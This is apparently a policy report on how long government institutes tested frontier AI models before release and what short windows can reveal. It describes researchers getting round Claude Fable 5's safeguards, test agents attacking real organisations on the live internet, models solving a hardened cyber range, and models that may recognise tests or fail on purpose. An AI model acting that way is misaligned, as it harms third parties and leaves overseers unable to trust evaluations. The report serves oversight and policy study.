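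The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the report revealed a weakness in the safeguards but no new danger from the model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment of the evidence.

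Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls had lasted 18 days. De Mooy counts 19, which fits general access returning on 1 July.

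The government disrupted Fable's release through export controls, not through the June order. There is no sign that its own testing before the launch alerted officials to the problem. They acted on a finding by another company's researchers, and the record doesn't show when they first heard of it. If they heard after Fable launched on 9 June, they learned of it up to three days after the launch. They could still act then because Fable ran as a service on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

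### GPT-5.6 Sol

The government's influence on OpenAI's next launch is better documented. On 26 June the company began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two smaller models. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had described its plans and the models' capabilities to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that the government had asked for a rollout limited to vetted partners. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

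It is less clear how much control officials had during those days. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. The Next Web called this a step beyond the review set out in the June order. The order provides for companies and officials to choose partners together, but it does not mention a government veto over individual customers or a delay before public release.

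The launch doesn't show the 30-day procedure in use either. OpenAI wrote that it was still helping the administration to develop the order's framework, and the classified benchmark was not due until August. The known delay of 13 days is R − P, the time between partner release and public release, whereas the order's 30 days apply to P − A, the government's time with the model before partners get it. P − A is unknown for this launch because OpenAI's announcement gives no date for the start of any government testing, and a briefing on a model's capabilities is not the same as working access to it.

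It is also unclear what finding, if any, led the government to request a restricted launch. OpenAI assessed that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government may have had its own evidence that Sol was more dangerous, or it may have wanted more time. It made the request before the order's deadline for deciding which models should count as covered.

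OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release, but did not want it to become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people defending computer networks. Anthropic, whose model the government had shut down two weeks earlier, thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

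## How long government testers have had, model by model

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave the date trusted partners got the model, but not the date any government tester did. Most major models come with a system card, the developer's report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Many of these cards mention outside testers but not how long they had. The times on record for government testers range from three working days to eight days, and all are for three models that Anthropic released between September 2025 and February 2026.

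### What a published length measures

Most of these figures appear in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that quotes the system cards and the testers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research, and miclchen then spot-checked and corrected it. For verified figures, miclchen advises going to the original sources. The list includes only models with an exact or approximate length of testing. Many others had outside tests of unknown length, so miclchen warns that the entries may not represent the industry.

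Even a published figure can be hard to interpret. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so its test could count as seven days or as two. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days for outside testing. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, describes what is apparently the same work as taking three weeks. The figures agree if the 15 days were working days, but differ by almost a week if they were calendar days.

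A fourth date makes the figures easier to compare. Let A again be the day testers get working access and R the day of release, and let E be the day the tests end. Then

R − A = (E − A) + (R − E).

Most published lengths are for E − A, the time the testers spent, so the testing window was at least that long. The rest of the window, R − E, is the most notice a minister could get of a finished result. Testers can report preliminary findings sooner, but those are more likely to change.

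### The British government's refusal to list models

AISI knows when it received each model, so the British government could publish the dates. In January 2026 it declined even to list the models. In a parliamentary question of 2 January, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether the institute had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

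The answer neither confirmed nor disputed the statement about Gemini 3. For Anthropic, at least, part of what the government withheld was already public, because the company's system cards had named AISI as a tester of two recent models and given the dates on which it got access or began work. In practice, the developer decides whether the public learns how long British government testers had with its model. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model was tested briefly or not at all.

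### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October, and on OpenAI's o1, whose full version followed in December. How long the testers had access is not established for either model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) seems to cite the joint report on o1 for the point that testers with little time may miss some of a model's abilities, and that more time could lead to clearer conclusions.

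Even exact dates for these tests would be weak evidence of current practice, because CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with both companies and more developers now share models with it.

### Anthropic's releases from September 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025 and released the model the following Monday, which left seven days for testing, five of them working days. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate the model. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" and the testers' work as a "very rapid turnaround".

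The dates for Claude Opus 4.5 are more complete. AISI began testing on Thursday 13 November 2025 and tested for eight days, and Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. The eight days must be calendar days, since an eighth working day would have fallen on the release date, so AISI finished on about 20 November, after six working days. The window before release was at least 11 days. About four of those days, including a weekend, remained after testing ended, so if AISI reported only once it had finished, ministers could have had no more than four days' notice.

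CAISI tested the same model for one week, but the start date has not been published. Its testers finished a few days before the launch if they started on the same day as AISI, but if they had the last week before the launch, they finished on the day of release, leaving no time to give notice beforehand.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, AISI had three working days and CAISI again had a one-week window. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January, so Anthropic had a version it could share with outsiders 12 days before the launch. It isn't clear whether AISI received the model late or had it for longer and spent only three days on it. Three working days is less than the one to two weeks AISI estimated in 2024 for its lightest round of automated tests.

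Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which came out with Opus 4 in May 2025. They do not say whether these evaluators worked for a government.

### Tests with incomplete dates

ITPro reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had not been able to test before release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If that is right, AISI had pre-release access to many more Anthropic models than the three for which the length of access has been published. ITPro also reported that AISI got access to "Mythos 5" when it launched in April. Mythos 5 came out in June, so ITPro probably meant Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public. It is not established when that access began or how long it lasted.

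Government and private testers spent weeks on Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, which is the closest there is to a fourth figure for Anthropic. Taken literally, "weeks" would be longer than any of the government tests with exact figures. But some of the testers may have joined late, and the thousands of hours that Anthropic reported can't be converted into days without knowing how many people took part.

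OpenAI has published some details of the work of CAISI, the American centre, but few dates. In July 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used this access to understand how the system was built and later attacked the released version. So at least part of the testing came too late to give advance notice, however long the early access was.

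Nothing OpenAI has published shows that American officials had working access to GPT-5.6 Sol by the day trusted partners did. If they did, they had at least 13 days before its public release, which would be longer than either of AISI's dated windows. According to teiss, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked having the government choose the customers.

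OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that "a limited amount of testing time" reduced the depth of AISI's analysis, but it doesn't say how long the institute had. AISI was studying monitorability, meaning how well a human or another program can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. It ran four tests but could not complete its agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a longer task using tools. The card doesn't say whether lack of time also prevented the institute from completing them.

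OpenAI published the card on 3 September, and its change log records no later addition of AISI's results, so AISI had finished this part of its work by that day. A Cabinet Office spokesperson later told ITPro that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", before its public release. The phrase could mean testing continued until shortly before the launch, or the spokesperson may have been thinking of the launch itself. The launch was staged, with selected businesses getting the model on 3 September and paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

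Altman told reporters that Astra also went through the White House's voluntary review and that officials asked for no changes to its safety measures. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports this but doesn't give the review's length. The agencies had finished the framework for such reviews by about 1 August. If Astra's review began only then, it lasted at most 33 days, and possibly much less.

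The most recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, mentions a cyber evaluation by AISI. Developers normally publish the card with the model, so AISI had probably tested it before release. AISI published its own report on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the model's public release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, UNIAN's Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article. AISI tested whether the model could break into a simulated company network, and each attempt took 15 hours on average. All 12 attempts would have taken more than a week if run one after another, but testers with enough computers can run them in parallel.

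AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol became publicly available in July and AISI could have tested it at any time after that, so its inclusion is not evidence of early access. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions.

The evidence that AISI had Google's Gemini 3 before release is the parliamentary question, which does not show how long AISI had the model. No government test of a particular xAI model has been established, although xAI signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026.

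### The government record

In the table below, "not established" means that the sources listed beside it do not say how long testers had. The developer may still have published the length elsewhere, such as in a system card. A dash means that some other detail is not established.

| Model | Government tester | Access or testing time | Version tested | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 (history) | AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, jointly | Not established | – | October and December 2024 | Charnock and colleagues (o1 only) |
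| Claude Opus 4 | – | Not established | – | May 2025 | – |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | "Early access"; length not established | Pre-release, then released system | July 2025 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | – | Not established | – | 7 August 2025 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | From 22 September; less than a week | Early snapshot | 29 September 2025 | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 | AISI | Not established | – | November 2025 | Question to Narayan |
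| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | From 13 November; 8 days | – | 24 November 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One-week window | – | 24 November 2025 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | – | 5 February 2026 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One-week window | – | 5 February 2026 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Not established | – | Announced April 2026; withheld from the public | ITPro |
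| GPT-5.5 | – | Not established | – | April 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government and AISI | "Weeks"; number not established | – | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic's June statement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US government (briefed) | Not established | – | Partners 26 June, public 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's preview announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "Limited"; length not established | – | From 3 September 2026 | OpenAI |
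| GPT-6 Astra | White House review | Not established | – | From 3 September 2026 | Yeni Şafak |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Not established | Cyber safeguards disabled | Mid-November 2026 | AISI; UNIAN |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 | – | Not established | – | 2026 | – |
| xAI's Grok models | – | Not established | – | 2025 and 2026 | – |

Five of the 19 rows give a length in days or weeks. All five come from Anthropic's system cards and cover models released no later than February 2026.

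### Windows given to independent testers

Independent testers have published more about their access. Their figures show what developers have been able to arrange, but they are not evidence of governments' access, since governments have separate agreements and may get a model earlier or later. The entries below come from miclchen, except those for Claude Sonnet 4 and for Apollo's work on Sonnet 4.5, which come from Charnock and colleagues.

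| Model | Tester | Access or testing time | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August to 9 September; 12 days | 12 September 2024 |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September; 6 days | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks | April 2025 |
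| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not named | One week | May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | From 10 July; three weeks of work | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; length not stated | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April; 8 days | April 2026 |

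METR's access to GPT-5 is apparently the longest well-documented case. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before it. A government institute working at the same pace would have given its minister less than a week's warning.

A short testing window can end without a formal assessment, as it did when Apollo tested Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided not to give one because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. The launch came 12 days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter.

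Some earlier periods look much longer than AISI's three days. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and its outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. Google gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". These figures don't prove that developers have cut testing from months to days, because the GPT-4 date marks the start of recruitment, and the GPT-4o period covers a whole programme in which individual testers may have had access only briefly.

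### The January 2026 paper on external access

Charnock and colleagues place the time testers get on a scale. It starts at no access before release, followed by less than a week, and ends at more than 20 business days. The researchers read public evaluation reports from AI companies and METR, earlier accounts of access, and proposed standards. They then sorted the practices into categories using existing literature and discussions with experts.

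The top category on the scale has no known example. The researchers write that no frontier company appears to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. Their examples of actual practice are the one-week tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They caution that they relied on public information, so actual access may differ. The paper doesn't separate government testers from private ones or list testing windows by model, so it can't be used to calculate an average for AISI or CAISI.

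The 20-day mark comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to a standard called AEF-1, testers often need at least that long to assess a substantially novel system. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, with at least 20 business days even at the lowest level. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20-day mark, and six with Opus 4.5, which is 30%.

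The paper lists several costs of longer windows. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers and may have to delay the release. A four-week test would have taken up half of the 56 days between Anthropic's releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model may also change during those four weeks, so that the testers' version no longer matches the released one. That objection is weakened by the fact that short windows can have the same problem. A week before Sonnet 4.5 launched, AISI had only an early snapshot of it.

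The number of days is also a poor measure of how much work testers did. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so that more days mean more expert hours, but an institute could assign 30 people to one model and three to the next. Testers also sometimes know a company's safeguards before the testing window opens. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how they work and of known weaknesses. A team with that knowledge can do more in a week than one seeing the safeguards for the first time, but the published window does not include the earlier work.

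### Typical length and trend

Government testers typically had about a week with each of Anthropic's main releases in those months. The five government figures are three, five at most, five, five and six working days, with a median of five, assuming each of CAISI's one-week windows was an ordinary working week. Other developers may have given testers more or less time. OpenAI gave METR between one and four weeks during 2025, and might have given the institutes similar or shorter periods.

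It is also unclear whether the published figures make testing periods look shorter or longer than they typically were. A developer may be more likely to report the length when it was short, to explain why the results are limited. But a company that gave a government two days, or no time at all, has a reason to leave the subject out of its system card.

The five figures show no trend. AISI's time went from at most five working days to six and then fell to three, while CAISI had a week both times. The figures cover just over four months, and all come from before the June 2026 order with its period of up to 30 days. Later evidence is mixed. The "weeks" of testing on Fable 5 suggest that windows may have become longer, but AISI's "limited" time with GPT-6 Astra three months later suggests that at least one tester still had too little. A ministry that wants to plan around a typical window can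 plan on about five working days, not counting the time the results take to reach it.

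## What testers can find out in days or weeks

In five working days, testers can find some dangers but don't have time to look properly for others. Institutes follow much the same steps to test for many different risks, and extra staff or money speeds up only some of those steps.

### The steps of an evaluation

The developer first has to connect the testers to the model. The testers need accounts, a secure connection and permission to send a very large number of requests, and they have to check that the model works with their own software. Hiring more testers barely shortens this step because the developer's engineers do much of the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with testers, and that both sides follow a common standard to spend less time negotiating terms.

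The testers then adapt their tests to the new model. It may handle tools differently from the last one, or the old tasks may be too easy for it. An institute can do much of this before the testing window opens if it knows roughly what the model will be like. Building a hard test from scratch takes much longer, and AISI's latest took five months.

Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, is harder to prepare in advance. Testers rewrite the prompts, supply better tools and improve the scaffold, which is the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Several people can try different approaches at once. But each improvement depends on seeing how the previous attempt failed, so a team of 20 won't be ten times as fast as a team of two.

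A model's output varies between attempts, so testers have to repeat each task. If a model breaks into a network in 30% of attempts, a single test has a 70% chance of missing that ability. Three attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and twelve about 1% of the time. In one comparison of open and closed models, AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, or 350 runs per model. Spending more money shortens this step more than any other, because testers can do the runs at the same time on separate machines.

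Testers also have to check the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A model may seem to have failed a task when the server crashed or the model refused, or seem to have passed by using a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked. Sometimes the transcripts contain something nobody was testing for. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, and the investigation that followed found the ten runs. Adding readers speeds up the checking, and software can pick out the transcripts most worth reading.

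Extra people help least with writing up the results, since someone has to weigh them all together and someone else has to review that judgement. Quality control and reporting can take longer than the tests, as AISI's 2024 estimate implies.

### What each level of access allows

Testers' conclusions also depend on what the developer lets them do with the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, based on both the depth of access and how much information the developer shares.

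AL1 is black-box access, in which testers send prompts and read the responses, including the model's chain of thought. They can also try earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company tells them in general terms what went into the training data and what its own tests found. If testers get the model to do something dangerous, they can report that it has that ability. If they fail, they can offer only basic assurance, because they have tried a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and someone with a better technique might succeed. The researchers consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

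AL2 adds grey-box access. Testers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), which often brings out abilities that prompts alone do not. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model answers a dangerous question correctly 2% of the time, a tester who can only read responses will see the correct answer about once in 50 tries. A tester with log-probabilities can detect that ability in far fewer tries. AL2 therefore gives a better estimate of the most a model can do, and the researchers recommend it for models with significantly greater capabilities.

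AL3 is white-box access, which lets testers inspect and alter the model's internal calculations. They can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, or for harmful behaviour that no prompt has triggered. The researchers suggest using it when the decision to release a model depends on the results. But most of the evidence that it works comes from open models, and no outside evaluator appears to have tried it on a closed one.

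Nobody has tested the levels by giving teams different access to the same model and comparing their findings. The scale is still useful for assessing government testing. Government testers have had some of the access in AL1 and AL2 but, where the length of their tests is known, far less time than any level requires.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests, and that they often find only the obvious weaknesses. Deeper access can partly make up for a short window, since log-probabilities let testers get reliable results from fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because testers don't have time to read them.

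### How cheap tests understate capability

AISI has measured how much testers can miss by ending each run too early. Tests of agents normally stop after a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised this limit step by step and recorded how often models succeeded at each level, using tasks that covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and health care. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates the paper to 3 July.

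Models needed a limit of at least 10 million tokens per run to solve about 8% of the cyber tasks, and some of those tasks took as many as 50 million. The newest models did even better with 100 million or more. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on the health care tasks every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes.

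AISI's estimates of cyber skill depended heavily on how many tokens the models could use. The institute measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. A minister who saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

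AISI still uses the lower limit for some purposes. Without it, the newest models succeed so often on the institute's narrow cyber tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit allows AISI to compare models, but the results understate what each can do.

The institute had found a similar effect with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and reported it in March. Larger token budgets are affordable for tasks of this kind. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that average, 350 runs would cost $3,500. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so steady progress on hard tasks takes exponentially more tokens. The study also had too few repeated runs to estimate success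 rates precisely.

Using more tokens usually takes more time as well. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. AISI has so far checked this only for cybersecurity and software, and individual tasks vary widely.

### The Zero Energy test

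Longer tasks matter most on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges, one of them a company network that took 32 steps to break into. The models got further with more tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

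The institute then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The centre found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which took this from another outlet's summary.

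Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and its computers have automatic protection. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's administrator, and AISI gave it no hints about how.

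GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

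GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The institute said the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. AISI believed both models could do more than the test had shown because they carried out original security research in ways it had not seen before. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper might each improve the results.

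But the range was also easier to attack than a real hardened network. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The result is therefore a minimum for what the models can do on this network, and it doesn't establish how they would fare against a company with a good security team and a correctly configured router. AISI plans to have models start both outside and inside the next version of the range.

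### How many runs fit into a window

At these speeds, the length of the window determines how many times testers can run Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra takes a median of 42.6 hours, so testers could complete one run in a 3-day (72-hour) window, or ten runs with ten copies of the network running side by side. The table assumes that every run takes the median time, that testing continues day and night, and that none of the window is spent on anything else.

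| Window | GPT-6 Astra, one at a time | GPT-6 Astra, ten at a time | GPT-6.2 Astra, one at a time | GPT-6.2 Astra, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 10 days | 5 | 50 | 15 | 150 |
| 30 days | 16 | 160 | 46 | 460 |

If setting up access, checking transcripts and writing up the findings take another five days in all, a 3-day window is too short for a finished result. In 10 days, testers working with one copy of the network would have time for 2 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 7 of GPT-6.2 Astra. In 30 days, they would have time for 14 or 38 runs, respectively.

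AISI seems to have run several copies of the network at once. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Those four days contain 96 hours, about half the time 12 runs would take one after another, so if the dates are right, some of the runs must have overlapped. All 12 would have cost about $2,000 at the median price, so the budget was hardly an obstacle. But testers need enough copies of the network and the developer's permission to use its model that heavily.

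Parallel runs are most valuable for finding abilities that show up only occasionally. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all fail, but only an 8% chance that 50 will. A 5% success rate is enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

But running more copies can't make a single run shorter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 4.7 million an hour. At that rate, a task requiring a billion tokens would take almost nine days. Faster models, or agents that divide a task among themselves, could shorten this time. Otherwise, as models become able to do longer tasks, a testing window of a few days will be too short to run the longest tasks even once.

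### How a short test can miss a danger

Testers may receive an early checkpoint that lacks an ability the released model gains in its last weeks of training. The developer can avoid this by waiting until the model is nearly finished, but then the testers have only days. Testers who get a new version halfway through have to decide which tests to repeat, and they may have learned little from the old version that applies to the new one.

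Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. With a few more weeks, testers could have started the model past the office systems and tested that ability directly.

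A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. The problem mainly affects tests of how a model is inclined to behave, but a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Repeating a test doesn't help, because the model can recognise it every time. Testers would need more realistic tests, which take time to build, or white-box access, which outside evaluators have apparently never had to a closed model.

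The last cause is a test that is too easy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum, the test could show only a small improvement. On Zero Energy, a harder test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its targets were different from AISI's, so the two findings may both be correct, but a minister who received only one of them would have had a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

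### Whether a short test is enough to detect a large jump

Testers can give early warning before they have a complete account of a model, because one genuine success proves that the model has an ability, even though failures can only suggest that it lacks one. If an institute had already had Zero Energy running when it received GPT-6 Astra, a typical first run would have shown the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol in less than two days. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have taken less than a day.

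OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support this argument. Before it had finished testing the model or released it, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level because the preliminary results were so strong. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A government given the same warning at the same time could have begun preparing, even if it took weeks longer to learn exactly what the model could do.

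This works only if a hard enough test is ready when the model arrives. Diario TI gives no date for GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, so AISI may not have had the range ready before the model's release in September. If it didn't, even a 30-day window would have been too short to build one. The next model will raise the same problem, because a range that two models solve every time can measure further progress only in speed and cost.

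The argument is also strongest for hacking, where testers can easily verify success, for example by checking whether the model recovered the administrator's password. They would find it much harder to establish whether a model's advice would help an amateur make a pathogen, and a few days of questions and answers can't settle that.

Testers need to check even a clear success before reporting it to a minister. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of Zero Energy had not caught the router's misconfiguration. If testers had warned a minister after the first successful run, they would have been right about how capable the model was, but they might have said it had broken in from outside, when the misconfigured router had already let it past the outer defences.

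## Developers' control over timing and access

Testers can warn a minister only if they get the model in time, and under a voluntary agreement the developer decides when they get it. The developer also sets the release date, so it controls how long they have to test the model before release. It chooses which version the testers receive, what to tell them about it, what they may publish, and whether to wait for their results before the launch.

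### What each decision does to the notice

A developer that shared its last model with an institute can withhold the next one. Ministers then get no warning from testing, though the company may still tell them something. Developers don't always make this decision freely. In 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

If the developer does share the model, the government's notice depends on the dates of access and release. Suppose AISI gets a model ten days before launch and needs eight days to test it and report to a minister. The minister then has two days' notice. If a rival's announcement prompts the developer to launch three days early, the minister gets the report a day after the release. Testing still takes as long, so each day the developer brings the launch forward reduces the minister's notice by a day.

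The version a developer shares affects how quickly testers find something and whether the finding will still apply to the released model. A developer can offer several versions at once. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI some models with no safeguards and others with full safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past the safeguards on a protected one.

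Information from the developer can save time too. OpenAI gives some outside testers "select evaluation results" showing where a new model has improved. Testers who know that a model has become better at hacking can test that first and report sooner. But the company chooses which results to share, so testers may take longer to find a danger that it has overlooked or prefers not to mention.

Ministers get the same notice whether or not publication is limited. The limits matter to people ministers don't brief, such as hospital managers, and they make it hard for outsiders to check how much notice the government had.

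A commitment by the developer to wait for test results before releasing a model probably matters most. If a developer promised not to release a model until at least seven days after a minister received the findings, the government would have at least seven days' notice, however long the tests took. None of the published agreements contains such a promise.

### The April 2025 report on OpenAI

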